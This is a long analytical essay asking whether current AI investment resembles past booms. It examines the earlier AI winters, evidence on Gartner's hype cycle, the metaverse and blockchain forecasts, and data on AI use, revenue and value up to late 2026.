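| Researchers rename their projects | Many worked on "machine learning" or "pattern recognition" |

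McDermott called this scenario unlikely, so he deserves more credit for identifying the weak points than for making a forecast. He knew what each programme had promised and what would happen to the field if several failed together.

### Research that advanced anyway

Research often continued while funders lost interest. Skinner calls the early and mid-1970s an "immensely fruitful" time for AI. Researchers developed better ways to represent knowledge, such as Minsky's frames, which store typical facts about a kind of object or event. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, and turned its reasoning component into a tool for other subjects. The expert systems of the 1980s grew out of this work.

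Neural networks, the basis of today's language models, were out of favour in both winters and during the boom between them. A leading 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart worked on them anyway. According to AAU, an association of research universities, the three researchers depended on steady funding from the US military and the government's medical and scientific research agencies. DARPA gave up its own self-driving vehicle, but the work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon's Navlab gave later developers an important foundation.

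Anyone who predicted AI's future in 1990 from the decline of expert-system companies would have been too pessimistic about the field, though right about the companies. A fall in AI investment now would also leave it unclear how capable AI could become, but it could slow progress more, because today's methods need far more expensive computers than Hinton's group did.

### Are the same causes present in late 2026?

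**Few funders.** In the 1970s, an AI laboratory could lose most of its income if one agency changed its mind. Developers now have many investors, including ordinary shareholders since Anthropic went public in November 2026. The recipients are much more concentrated than the investors. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $227 billion, about 46% of the $495.5 billion in funding that CB Insights counted for the first nine months of 2026.

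Having many investors also protects a company less than it might seem, because they read the same news and can all sell in the same week. ALPAC took more than two years to produce its report, whereas Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price within about a week. The November sell-off supports the view that investors had overpaid, but it is not yet a winter. Funding in the first nine months of 2026 was far higher than a year earlier.

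Reliance on outside capital is the closest similarity to the earlier booms. OpenAI raised $132 billion from investors between January and September. The Wall Street Journal put its annualised revenue, which usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, at $50 billion at the end of November. At that rate, nine months of revenue would be $37.5 billion, and OpenAI raised about 3.5 times that amount. The revenue figure is unaudited, and the true ratio is higher if revenue was lower earlier in the year. The ratio does not measure OpenAI's losses, since the company may not have spent all the money it raised.

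If investors stopped funding it, OpenAI could train fewer new models and keep selling its existing ones, an option Michie's laboratory did not have in 1973. This would work only if customers pay more than those models cost to run, which we cannot determine from revenue figures alone.

Heavy capital spending makes a pause in revenue growth more dangerous. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing equipment by 2025, and developers commit to new data centres a year or more before they can use them. They therefore still have to pay for them if revenue stops growing, as OpenAI's did in the autumn of 2026.

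**Brittle products.** ALPAC's complaint about corrected translations applies to any system whose work a person has to check. Suppose that someone needs t minutes to do a job and c minutes to check an AI system's attempt. The attempt is right with probability p, and the person redoes the job whenever it is wrong. The average time is then:

c + (1 − p) × t

Using the system saves time only if its chance of being right is greater than the time needed to check its work divided by the time needed to do the job without it. For a 60-minute job with a 15-minute check, the system needs to be right more than 25% of the time. If the check takes 45 minutes, it needs to be right more than 75% of the time. At Georgetown, correcting a machine translation took at least as long as translating from scratch, so the machine saved no time.

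Today's models are most useful where checking is quick, as it is for much programming. In METR's November tests, they still did worse on tasks that require judgement, which usually take people longer to check. But language models have largely avoided the upkeep problem that expert systems had. DEC's 59 specialists maintained rules for one company, whereas the developer of a language model can improve it for every customer at once.

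Cheaper general-purpose computers displaced Lisp machines, but ordinary processors are unlikely to displace AI chips in the same way, because their performance has flattened while specialised chips are now far better at the arithmetic that neural networks need.

Cheaper models are a more serious threat to developers' income. If costs keep falling five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, and competition forces developers to pass the savings on to customers, a task that brings in $1 today will bring in 10 to 20 cents next year. A developer then has to sell five to ten times as much of the same service, or keep offering something better, to maintain its revenue. Makers of Lisp machines faced similar price pressure, but they could not make up for it by finding millions of new customers.

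**Missed dates.** In 1960, Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in an organisation within much less than 25 years, but by 1985 they still could not. Some recent forecasts have instead underestimated AI capabilities, including one of how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning.

Companies can now fall short of their financial promises more easily. Shareholders in a listed company can compare its revenue with its forecasts every quarter, and they may lose patience even while the technology improves. Marcus makes this argument about the trillions invested, and a funding collapse could plausibly begin this way without any technical failure. A long stagnation in AI research would need a further cause, such as another end to growth in computing or a method that stops yielding gains.

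### Predictions of a new winter since 2018

People have predicted another winter several times during the present boom. In January 2018, Marcus warned that excessive hype about deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, could cause one. That May, Filip Piekniewski, an AI researcher, published a blog post titled "AI Winter Is Well on Its Way", which relied heavily on the troubles of self-driving cars. Global private investment in AI did not fall in any year from 2018 to 2021.

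In March 2022, Marcus argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Investment fell that year, but capability kept improving. In the first nine months of 2026, AI companies raised more than five times the 2022 total, although the two figures come from different organisations, which may count different deals.

So far, these predictions have been wrong about the years that followed them. They are a few well-known examples, so we can't tell from them how often such warnings are wrong. Piekniewski compared a winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen eventually but impossible to time. Nobody can prove a forecast like that wrong. McDermott's 1984 scenario was more useful because it covered five years and named particular programmes, so people could check it.

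### How much can two winters tell us?

Two episodes give only a very rough base rate. Suppose that AI was at risk of a winter from its founding in 1956 until 1974, from 1980 to 1987, and from 2000 to 2026. That makes 51 years, in which two winters began:

2 / 51 ≈ 3.9% a year

At this rate, the chance of a winter beginning in the next five years is about 18%. (The match with the rate of plateaus in AI Impacts' collection is a coincidence.) But if winters start at random, two winters are compatible with any rate from about 0.5% to 14% a year, so the five-year chance could be anywhere from 2% to 51%.

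Even the number of AI winters is uncertain. If Haigh is right, there has been one, from 1987 to about 2010. That leaves 47 years in which a winter could have started, so the chance of one starting is 2.1% a year, or about 10% over five years. Both calculations also assume that the risk has stayed the same since 1956, although private investors have largely replaced the government agencies that paid for early AI.

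The AI winters are better evidence of how a boom can fail than of how often booms fail, because a list of winters leaves out the booms that ended well. They show that funders can abandon a whole field after a few prominent projects disappoint, and that a product can work well for one company but be too expensive for most others to maintain.

Haigh points out that relational databases, which store data in linked tables, reached the market at about the same time as expert systems. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, and both led to start-ups with close ties to universities. Pioneers of both won Turing Awards. Relational databases became standard equipment for large companies and made Oracle one of the world's most successful businesses, but expert systems failed because most customers could not build the skills to use them effectively.

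## Do new technologies usually go through a hype cycle?

Most new technologies do not seem to go through a full hype cycle, in which expectations peak, collapse and then recover to a modest level. In the best-known count, about a fifth did. Sceptics still cite the model to predict that enthusiasm for AI will collapse, while optimists use it to argue that success will follow. Startup Daily's *The current AI frenzy sounds a lot like 2017's blockchain promise* calls AI "a textbook example of a tech hype cycle" and predicts that people will find more suitable uses for it once the excitement fades.

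### Gartner's model

Jackie Fenn introduced the hype cycle in 1995 as an analyst at Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on buying technology. According to Gerard, a system administrator who writes critically about blockchain, she adapted a graph from a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick had noticed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's IT department. He wanted to help readers tell technologies with a future from those that would fail, and did not assume that they would all follow one path. Fenn later called the cycle "really an observation we were seeing with technology" (quoted in Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle*, 2022).

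Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe five stages.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Technology Trigger | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, usually before a usable product exists |
| Peak of Inflated Expectations | Start-ups multiply, and problems with early products bring bad press |
| Trough of Disillusionment | The media lose interest and many suppliers merge or fail, while others improve their products |
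| Slope of Enlightenment | Companies learn where the technology is useful; at the start, often far fewer than 5% of potential users have it |
| Plateau of Productivity | Mainstream adoption begins, at about 30% of the target users |

The 2003 report labels the vertical axis "Visibility", but Gartner now says the axis measures expectations, in the notes to its *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024). Neither quantity has a unit, and the two can move in opposite directions. For example, a disastrous product launch can make a technology more visible while lowering what people expect of it.

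Linden and Fenn explain that media excitement drives the first part of the curve, while better performance and growing adoption drive the second. The rise to the peak and the later climb up the slope therefore represent different things, although the chart draws them as one line.

Gartner's analysts decide together where each technology belongs on the hype cycle. They judge it mainly by hype early in the cycle, and later by its maturity, performance and adoption. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* lists stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries among the evidence they use. Gartner also labels each technology with the number of years it expects the technology to take to reach the plateau, or with "obsolete before plateau", according to SmartData Collective.

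### How many technologies complete the cycle?

Academic tests have mostly used Gartner's own records. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined the two theories behind the curve, a burst of expectations and an S-curve of technical performance, and then followed technologies through Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. That is a short period for such a test, since Linden and Fenn say technologies normally take five to eight years to complete the cycle.

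Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies in the company's reports. They suggested adding peaks, disappointments and recoveries to older models of how technologies mature, without necessarily keeping the hype cycle itself.

Venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts of emerging technologies after finding no existing retrospective. His *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016) reports that only a handful of the more than 200 technologies on the charts appeared early and then moved through the stages roughly as the model predicts. More than 50 appeared in only one year. A summary from his firm, Icon Ventures, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, says Gartner's predictions held up "Not that well".

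Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle. He thought people believe in it because they remember the technologies that succeeded, which are all around them, and forget the ones that failed.

In 2024, The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended his work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement, then despondency, then widespread adoption. Six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough do not recover.

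Together the two figures imply a third. If the technologies that recovered from the trough are the same ones that completed the cycle, the share that entered the trough is:

0.20 / 0.40 = 50%

So about 20% completed the cycle, 30% entered the trough and did not recover, and the other half never entered it. Some of that half succeeded without a bust, and The Economist gives solar power and social media as examples. It names carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers among the technologies that have not recovered.

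These numbers are rough. The article does not say how many technologies it covers or exactly what counts as a recovery. The sample also leans toward hyped technologies. Fenn said in 2010 that Gartner's emerging-technologies chart features technologies with particularly high levels of hype, as well as less noticed ones that Gartner thinks could matter (quoted in Bicheno, 2010, *The hype cycle*). Among all new technologies, probably fewer than a fifth go through the full cycle.

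The figure of six in ten may be too high, because some technologies recover after a very long time. Speech recognition was on Gartner's first chart in 1995, and Mullany lists it among the technologies that seemed almost ready but took decades longer. By July 2014, it was the only technology on the plateau of that year's Gartner chart, according to The Register (2014). In 2003, four years before Netflix began streaming films, Linden and Fenn listed video on demand as a "ghost" technology, one that basically works but that too few people want.

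### Why the model is hard to refute

Late recoveries also make it hard to tell when the model has failed, because a technology that has spent 15 years in the trough could be a failure or just a slow success. Linden and Fenn allow two to four years for a fast technology and one or two decades for a slow one. Mark Raskino, another Gartner analyst, told The Irish Times that a cycle can last 10 to 30 years, while Gartner writes in its current notes that a cycle often takes three to five.

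The 2003 report also describes exceptions. Fast technologies can skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies go through enthusiasm and disappointment repeatedly, and others become extinct before they reach the plateau. The report lists AI as a phoenix. The model is therefore consistent with either another collapse in enthusiasm for AI or a quick rise to mainstream use without one.

Technologies also disappear from the charts without explanation or first appear partway through the cycle. Gerard notes that smartphones first appeared in 2006, already on the Slope of Enlightenment. An entry that disappears may have failed, succeeded, or stopped interesting Gartner's analysts, so Mullany's 50 single-year entries cannot all be counted as failures. Other technologies change names. Linden and Fenn describe how machine learning and statistical methods merged into "data mining" in the 1990s.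 Anyone testing the model has to decide whether data mining was a new technology or machine learning on the Slope of Enlightenment.

People can disagree about which stage a technology is in. The Economist cites cloud computing as a technology that rose in "a pretty straight line", with no euphoria and no bust. But Gartner placed it in the trough in 2014. Cloud computing is therefore either a counterexample to the hype cycle or a good illustration of it, depending on whose judgement one accepts.

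Gartner's labels for how many years a technology will take to reach the plateau are easier to check. If Gartner expects a technology to get there within five years and it does not, the forecast was wrong. But each forecast is about a single technology, and a forecaster could make it without the curve. If it fails, Gartner can change the date and keep the curve.

### Where Gartner has placed generative AI

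Goldman (2024) notes in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, appeared in a Gartner hype cycle report as early as 2020. ChatGPT came out two years later.

| Year | Gartner's placement of generative AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | At the Peak of Inflated Expectations |
| 2024 | Just past the peak |
| 2025 | In the Trough of Disillusionment |
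| 2026 | Still in the trough |

Other observers interpret the same years differently. *The deflating AI bubble is inevitable and healthy*, a 2024 column, reported that Gartner had placed generative AI in the "Trough of Despondency" that summer. In February 2025, UKTN's *Are we nearing the peak of the AI hype cycle?* discussed whether AI had even reached the peak yet.

Gartner deserves some credit for 2023, because many buyers were disappointed. The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* describes a technology executive whose corporate clients complained that they had spent money on AI with little result. A Gartner survey found that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach.

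The placement was a poor guide to spending. Fortune (2025) reported Gartner's forecast that worldwide AI spending would reach nearly $1.5 trillion in 2025 and pass $2 trillion in 2026. Gartner has since raised the 2026 figure to $2.7 trillion, 49.5% more than in 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*. (Part of the increase may be because Gartner now also counts AI assistants for consumers.) Gartner expects the market for generative models to grow by 117%, in a year when it considers generative AI clearly in the trough.

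Expectations for AI can fall while spending on it rises. Gartner says companies are turning away from large transformation projects and toward simple AI functions in software they already use, which is consistent with both trends. But so far the "trough" has not brought the collapse in spending that the word might suggest.

A technology's placement on the curve does not follow adoption very closely either. ServerNews' *Gartner* summarises a Gartner hype cycle of 30 generative AI technologies, none of which had reached the plateau. Yet Gartner judged that applications such as coding assistants and image generators had already captured more than half of their target market, and under the 2003 rule the plateau begins at about 30%. Gartner may have changed its criteria since then, or may be holding these applications back because of their errors and copyright problems. In either case, readers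 can no longer assume that a technology that has not reached the plateau has few users.

The choice of name matters even more. On 28 September 2026, Gartner's Japanese branch published a chart of cloud and AI technologies with "frontier AI" at the peak, according to ITmedia's *Newオンプレミス、RAG、SREはもう“幻滅期”* (2026). Frontier AI here means the most advanced models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models are also the leading examples of generative AI, so people can cite Gartner in 2026 to claim either that AI is at the peak or that it is in the trough.

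### Is it only a guide for buyers?

Gartner's defenders can reply that the chart was meant to help companies decide when to buy, not to be a law of technology. Gartner tells clients to weigh an early move against their appetite for risk, and Linden and Fenn mainly advise against investing in a technology just because it is fashionable or ignoring it just because it has gone out of fashion. This advice is sensible, and a buyer can follow it without believing that most technologies recover.

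Gartner has often claimed more than this. The 2003 report says the model sets the expectation that most technologies will "inevitably" pass through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, because people stay the same even when technologies differ. According to the review *A model for picking technology winners?*, Fenn and Raskino's book on the subject claims to offer managers a proven way to anticipate innovation in their industry. Gartner's website calls the chart an "objective map", though the small print on the same page says its publications consist of opinions that readers should not treat as statements of fact.

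A buyer's decision can also depend on whether the stronger claim is true. Suppose a company has a disappointing pilot project in a technology now in the trough. Continuing the project would cost $100,000 and pay off only if the technology recovers. If recovery were nearly certain, a payoff slightly above $100,000 would justify the cost. With The Economist's estimate of a 40% chance of recovery, the payoff would have to exceed $250,000. A guide that makes recovery look like the normal next stage will lead some buyers to keep projects going for too long.

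### What "AI is at the peak" adds to a forecast

The claim that AI is at the peak of a hype cycle means that expectations are high and about to fall. Share prices and press coverage can show that expectations are high without reference to a hype cycle. Calling this the peak adds no independent evidence for the forecast that they will fall, because nobody can identify a peak with confidence until expectations have fallen. It also doesn't indicate when they will fall, since the cycle can last anywhere from two years to three decades.

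The Economist's count is more useful because it provides a base rate. About 30% of the technologies it followed rose, fell and had not come back. A forecaster who knew only that AI was heavily promoted might start with roughly a 30% chance of lasting disappointment.

But the estimate should be lower for AI. Linden and Fenn say that at the peak of hype a technology normally has almost no users and its products work poorly, whereas some generative AI applications are already used by most of their target market. A fall in expectations would therefore be more likely to hurt investors and AI companies than to end everyday use.

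A technology's position on the hype cycle adds almost nothing to a forecast of its capability. Gartner moved generative AI from the peak to the trough between 2023 and 2025, while the models kept improving.

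## How far does the comparison with the metaverse and blockchain hold?

The comparison holds fairly well for how people promoted these technologies, but not for how many people use them. The metaverse drew a tiny share of the users that forecasters expected, and most ordinary business never moved to blockchains, whereas AI chatbots already have hundreds of millions of regular users. Sceptics who cite the two earlier booms have a better case when they question whether AI produces enough value to justify its cost, which is still uncertain.

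### The metaverse forecasts of 2022

Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to show that it meant to build the metaverse, and large forecasts followed within months. McKinsey (2022) estimated that the metaverse could be worth up to $5 trillion by 2030, including $2.6 trillion from online shopping and $270 billion from virtual learning. Gaming, the main use of virtual worlds at the time, made up $125 billion, or 2.5% of the total.

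Citi's *Metaverse and Money* (2022) forecast a market of $8 trillion to $13 trillion by 2030, with about five billion users. The number of users depended almost entirely on the definition. According to My Startup World's *Metaverse economy could be $10 trillion plus, says Citibank*, the bank's experts suggested one billion if only people with virtual or augmented reality devices counted, and up to five billion if everyone with a mobile phone did. Citi chose the broader definition, and about five billion people already had mobile phones, so its user forecast was almost certain to be met.

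The dollar figure came from a short multiplication, which Citi (2022) set out in a table:

market = world GDP × digital share of GDP × metaverse share of the digital economy

Citi assumed a world GDP of $127.9 trillion. If the digital economy is 25% of that and the metaverse is 40% of the digital economy, the market is $12.8 trillion. Citi's table covers digital shares from 15% to 30% and metaverse shares from 10% to 50%, which give results from $1.9 trillion to $19.2 trillion. The calculation does not include any measure of whether people wanted to spend time in virtual worlds. Citi was also estimating a "total addressable market", the most that sellers could earn if they reached every possible customer, not forecasting sales. Press coverage left out much of this. The headline of Morris (2022), *Citi says metaverse economy could be worth $13 trillion by 2030*, gave only the $13 trillion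 figure, without a range.

Gartner (2022) predicted in February 2022 that by 2026, 25% of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse for work, shopping, education or entertainment, and 30% of the world's organisations would have products ready for it. But it warned companies against investing heavily in any particular metaverse, because it was too early to know which would last.

Nine days later, Gartner (2022) published a survey of 324 American consumers. About 35% had never heard of the metaverse, and only 6% felt able to explain it to someone else.

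### Who came to the metaverse

A quarter of the world's population is about two billion people. Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users in 2022, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal obtained. Meta had aimed for 500,000 by the end of that year.

Gartner's definition covered any device and any seller, so one company's product is a narrow test of its forecast. Including Roblox, an online platform where people play in worlds that other users build, makes the test more generous. Roblox had about 150 million daily users in late 2025, and they spent well over an hour a day there on average. How well the forecast held up therefore depends on which products count as part of the metaverse.

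| What counts as the metaverse | Approximate users | Gartner's forecast of two billion |
|---|---|---|
| One shared world for work, shopping and play | None, because nobody has built it | Missed |
| Horizon Worlds | Under 200,000 a month in 2022 | Too high by a factor of 10,000 |
| Roblox | 150 million a day in late 2025 | Too high by a factor of about 13 |
| Anything online that a phone can reach | Over five billion | Met, but it was already true in 2022 |

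The first definition is closest to Gartner's, because Gartner expected separate online activities to move into "a single environment". By any definition that distinguishes the metaverse from the ordinary internet, the forecast failed badly.

Investment in the metaverse looked much stronger than its use. It came to about $120 billion in the first months of 2022, according to slides from McKinsey's *Value creation in the metaverse* (2022). Mergers and acquisitions made up $90 billion to $100 billion of this, and most of that was probably Microsoft's $69 billion agreement to buy Activision Blizzard, an established games company. In the same slides, a quarter of the executives surveyed expected the metaverse to bring in more than 15% of their company's revenue within five years.

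Meta kept spending for much longer. Its Reality Labs division, which makes headsets, smart glasses and virtual worlds, had operating losses of $13.7 billion in 2022, $16.1 billion in 2023, $17.7 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025, or about $67 billion in four years. Part of this went into glasses, so the total overstates what Meta spent on virtual worlds. In January 2026 Meta began cutting about a tenth of the division's staff, and the next month it said Horizon Worlds would focus almost entirely on mobile phones.

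### The blockchain forecasts

The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports a March 2015 survey, with 816 responses, that asked technology executives and experts when they expected each of 21 changes to happen. One of the changes was that 10% of world GDP would be "stored on blockchain technology". The average answer was 2027, but this left out everyone who had answered "never". The share who expected it by 2025 was 57.9%.

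The World Economic Forum later misreported its own survey. *Technology Tipping Points* (2016), its programme for a meeting that year, gave the expected date as 2020.

The prediction is hard to score because GDP is a year's output, which can't be stored on a blockchain. The closest measure is the value of the assets recorded on blockchains as a share of annual GDP. World GDP was roughly $115 trillion in 2025, so the 10% threshold would be about $11.5 trillion. At their peak in October 2025, all cryptocurrencies together were worth a little over $4 trillion, or less than 4% of GDP. The forecast still has a year to run, but this value would have to nearly triple from its peak. It also mostly reflects what investors will pay for the currencies, which has little to do with how much ordinary business companies conduct on blockchains.

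The same survey gives a useful comparison, because the respondents were just as wrong about many other technologies.

| Change | Share who expected it by 2025 | Situation in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 91.2% | Nowhere near |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 78.8% | About three quarters did |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78.2% | Well under 1% |
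| 10% of world GDP is on blockchains | 57.9% | Under 4%, on a generous measure |

Respondents had more confidence in 19 of the other 20 changes than in the blockchain one. Internet access also missed its target, yet it grew from 43% of the world's population to about three quarters in ten years. A missed forecast means that the forecasters were too hopeful, but we have to look at how much people use the technology to judge whether it disappointed.

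Gartner forecast that blockchain would add $176 billion of business value by 2025 and $3.1 trillion by 2030, which would require growth of about 77% a year between those dates. No statistical office measures the business value blockchain adds, so nobody can say exactly how far off the 2025 forecast was, but two of the best-known projects had failed by then.

TradeLens was a shared record of container shipments that IBM and the shipping company Maersk launched in 2018. In November 2022 they announced they would close it, because they had not achieved the industry-wide cooperation it needed. The same month, the Australian Securities Exchange stopped work on a blockchain replacement for the system that settles its share trades, after an outside review found serious problems with the design. The exchange wrote off about A$250 million.

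### Why TradeLens needed everyone at once

TradeLens failed for a reason that does not apply to most uses of AI. A shared record of shipments is useful only if the companies that handle a shipment all use it. Suppose that five companies handle each shipment and that half of all companies have joined. If they join independently of one another, the chance that all five are members is:

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

Even when 90% of companies have joined, the record is complete for only 59% of shipments. The early members pay for a system that seldom works for them, which gives other companies a reason to wait before joining.

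The metaverse had a similar problem. A virtual office is little use to someone whose colleagues are not in it, and the first visitors to a virtual world find it empty. A person who asks a chatbot to correct a spreadsheet benefits even if nobody else uses chatbots. This is probably a large part of why chatbots spread so much faster, and it is a reason not to expect AI adoption to stall as these projects did.

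Some uses of AI do need cooperation. A hospital, for example, may have to change its records, its staff's duties and its insurance before an AI system saves it money. The slow progress of blockchain in business is a better guide to these uses.

### What survived of blockchain

Cryptocurrencies have survived several crashes, and people still hold trillions of dollars' worth of them. The total value of stablecoins, which their issuers promise to exchange for ordinary money at a fixed rate, passed $300 billion in 2025. People use them to trade other cryptocurrencies and, increasingly, to send money abroad.

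In its March 2026 essay *We were wrong about blockchain. We're making the same mistake with AI*, the technology conference NEXT, which had promoted blockchain from 2016, lists other survivors. They include automated lending, the betting market Polymarket, and bonds and money market funds that firms such as BlackRock and JPMorgan now record on blockchains. NEXT points out that in each case the software handles a transaction whose conditions it can check itself. A lending program can automatically sell a borrower's cryptocurrency when its price falls too far, but a program that pays for a house needs someone outside the blockchain to confirm that the seller owned it.

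Whether blockchain succeeded also depends on how success is measured. An investor who bought bitcoin in 2015 made an enormous profit, while a company that spent money on a shared supply-chain record in 2018 probably lost it. Most people don't use a blockchain for anything. In the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2024, fewer than one in ten American adults had held or used cryptocurrency in the past year, and about 2% had used it for payments.

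The forecasts have continued. Citi later predicted that tokenised assets, meaning ordinary assets whose ownership a blockchain records, could be worth almost $4 trillion by 2030. It defined success as a billion users who do not realise they are using a blockchain.

### The case that AI repeats the pattern

NEXT's essay is one of the more careful arguments because it comes from people who were wrong about blockchain. NEXT's speakers had promised that blockchain would break up the big internet platforms and spread ownership more widely. When this did not happen, NEXT stopped covering the subject without reviewing what it had published. It now sees similar promises that AI will give everyone a personal tutor, doctor or lawyer, and notes that a few companies own the expensive infrastructure.

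Despite its title, the essay concedes that AI's adoption is "more genuine" than blockchain's and its economic value "more real". It argues that people talk about AI as they did about blockchain and ignore practical limits in the same way, not that AI will fail as blockchain did. Its main example is Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres. NEXT writes that more than a year after the announcement, the joint venture had hired no staff and begun no construction. This is a fair criticism of the venture, but it leaves out that a large data centre built under the Stargate name in Abilene, Texas, was already running in 2025.

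NEXT predicts that AI will transform work whose results a computer or a person can check against a clear standard, such as code that has to pass tests. It expects decisions about hiring, lending or medical care to stay with people, because someone has to answer for them. This resembles the earlier point that AI improves fastest where answers are checkable, but the reason here is accountability, which limits who makes the final decision much more than how much of the work AI does. If a loan officer who used to spend an hour on each application now spends five minutes approving an AI system's assessment, she is still responsible for the loan but does over 90% less work on it.

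In *What is AI actually worth?*, Stephen Diehl, a programmer and longtime critic of cryptocurrency, argues that venture capitalists had billions of dollars to invest after crypto and the metaverse collapsed, and rushed into AI because it was the last plausible growth story. He says executives then bought AI because they were afraid of being left behind, with encouragement from consultants. He thinks AI is a lasting industry, but one worth "tens of billions, not trillions".

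Diehl also cites a finding that 95% of corporate AI projects fail. This probably comes from a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project, which found that about 5% of companies' pilot projects had produced a measurable financial return. The sample was small, and a project could count as a failure because it had not paid off within months. The report also found that employees at over 90% of the companies used their own AI tools for work. Informal use was common even though formal projects were disappointing, unlike with the metaverse, where companies built virtual offices that few people used.

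The 2023 essay *AI is not a paradigm shift. But it could be useful* based its forecast on a comparison with NFTs, blockchain tokens that record ownership of items such as digital pictures. NFT prices had just collapsed, and the essay predicted that AI would "come crashing down" within a few years, that some AI companies would fail, and that modest but useful applications would remain. Its author asked readers to hold him to this if AI kept growing exponentially instead. Three years later, AI shares have fallen sharply from a record, but funding and use are far above their 2023 levels. "A few years" is vague enough that the forecast could still come true.

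Ed Zitron, a technology columnist who also runs a public relations firm, is the best-known writer to make this case. In 2024 he argued that businesses were hardly using generative AI, that it cost too much to run, and that it had reached or nearly reached the limit of its abilities. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* quotes him telling Vanity Fair that, without "all of the insane financialization", language models are probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of $50 billion in November 2026. Zitron could reply that much of this revenue comes from start-ups spending their investors' money, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much.

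### How many people use AI

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon have a billion weekly users. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* quotes this announcement and adds that more than half of Americans use AI chatbots at least once a week. About 30% of the 500 largest US companies have contracts with a leading AI start-up.

These figures differ greatly from those for the metaverse and blockchain, but a weekly user may have asked only one question, and the billion is OpenAI's own count. AI would almost certainly also fail Gartner's standard for the metaverse, which was a quarter of humanity using it for an hour a day. A billion people is about 12% of the world's population, and most of them probably use ChatGPT for much less than an hour a day. AI has been a success by what people normally expect from a new product, though perhaps not by what its promoters promise.

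Use by companies looks smaller, and the measured share depends on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms about AI every two weeks. In autumn 2023, 3.7% said they used it to produce goods or services, and by August 2025 9.7% did. The bureau then widened the question to include any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share jumped to about 18%. Most of that jump came from the new wording, so the figures from before and after the change do not form one trend.

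The survey also counts a small shop and a large bank as one firm each. Since large firms are more likely to use AI, the share of employees who work for a firm that uses AI is higher than the share of firms that use it. Employees can also use a chatbot without their manager knowing. So half the population can use AI every week while fewer than one firm in five reports using it.

Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, proposes a stricter test than counting users. He writes that the car changed how American towns looked within 25 years of becoming a mass product, and that anyone on a hill at night could see the difference electric light made. He asks believers in AI to show him changes on that scale. This is a good test of the claim that AI is already as important as electricity, and AI does not pass it. But ChatGPT has existed for only four years, not 25, and changes in office work are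 much harder to see than changes in towns or lighting.

### Is the use worth what it costs?

Evidence on value is weaker and less favourable than evidence on use. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of companies, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, but only 39% reported any effect on operating profit. Most of those put the effect at less than 5% of profit. The gap would fit Diehl's explanation that companies buy AI out of fear, but it could also arise because companies need time to reorganise their work, or because competition forces them to pass savings on to customers. We can't tell from the survey which of these explanations is right.

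People can also misjudge how much value they get from a technology. In a 2025 experiment, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Afterwards the programmers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that AI now probably made programmers faster, but it did not trust its estimate. Many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI, so they avoided the experiment or left out tasks where they expected AI to help most.

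That unwillingness is evidence of value, since nobody forced the programmers to keep using AI. The Argument makes a similar point about customers who pay for AI themselves. Its writer pays $100 a month for Claude and gets "comfortably more" than that in return. A reader commented that this misses the question, because society may still be spending more on AI than it gets back.

An AI product can be valuable to its customers and still lose money. A subscription can be worth $100 to a customer but cost the developer $150 to provide, with investors paying the difference. Zitron argues that this is happening. He reports that some subscribers to OpenAI's programming tool, who pay $200 a month, can use $1,000 to $2,000 worth of computation in a week. The Argument replies that an all-you-can-eat restaurant also loses money on its hungriest guests.

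The reply works only if such users are rare. Someone who uses $1,000 of computation a week costs more than $4,000 a month, which is what 20 subscribers pay in total. If more than about 5% of subscribers were like this, OpenAI would lose money even if the rest cost nothing. Zitron's figures are probably too high, because they seem to be based on the prices OpenAI charges for computation, which may be well above what it pays. Neither a few extreme cases nor the restaurant analogy can establish whether the product as a whole loses money.

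Epoch AI looked at the same problem over the life of one model. According to The Argument's summary, OpenAI made money by running GPT-5 for its customers, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before a newer model replaced it. This is a better basis for scepticism than the comparison with blockchain, because a sceptic can accept that customers find the product useful and still question whether a developer can ever stop spending long enough to profit from it.

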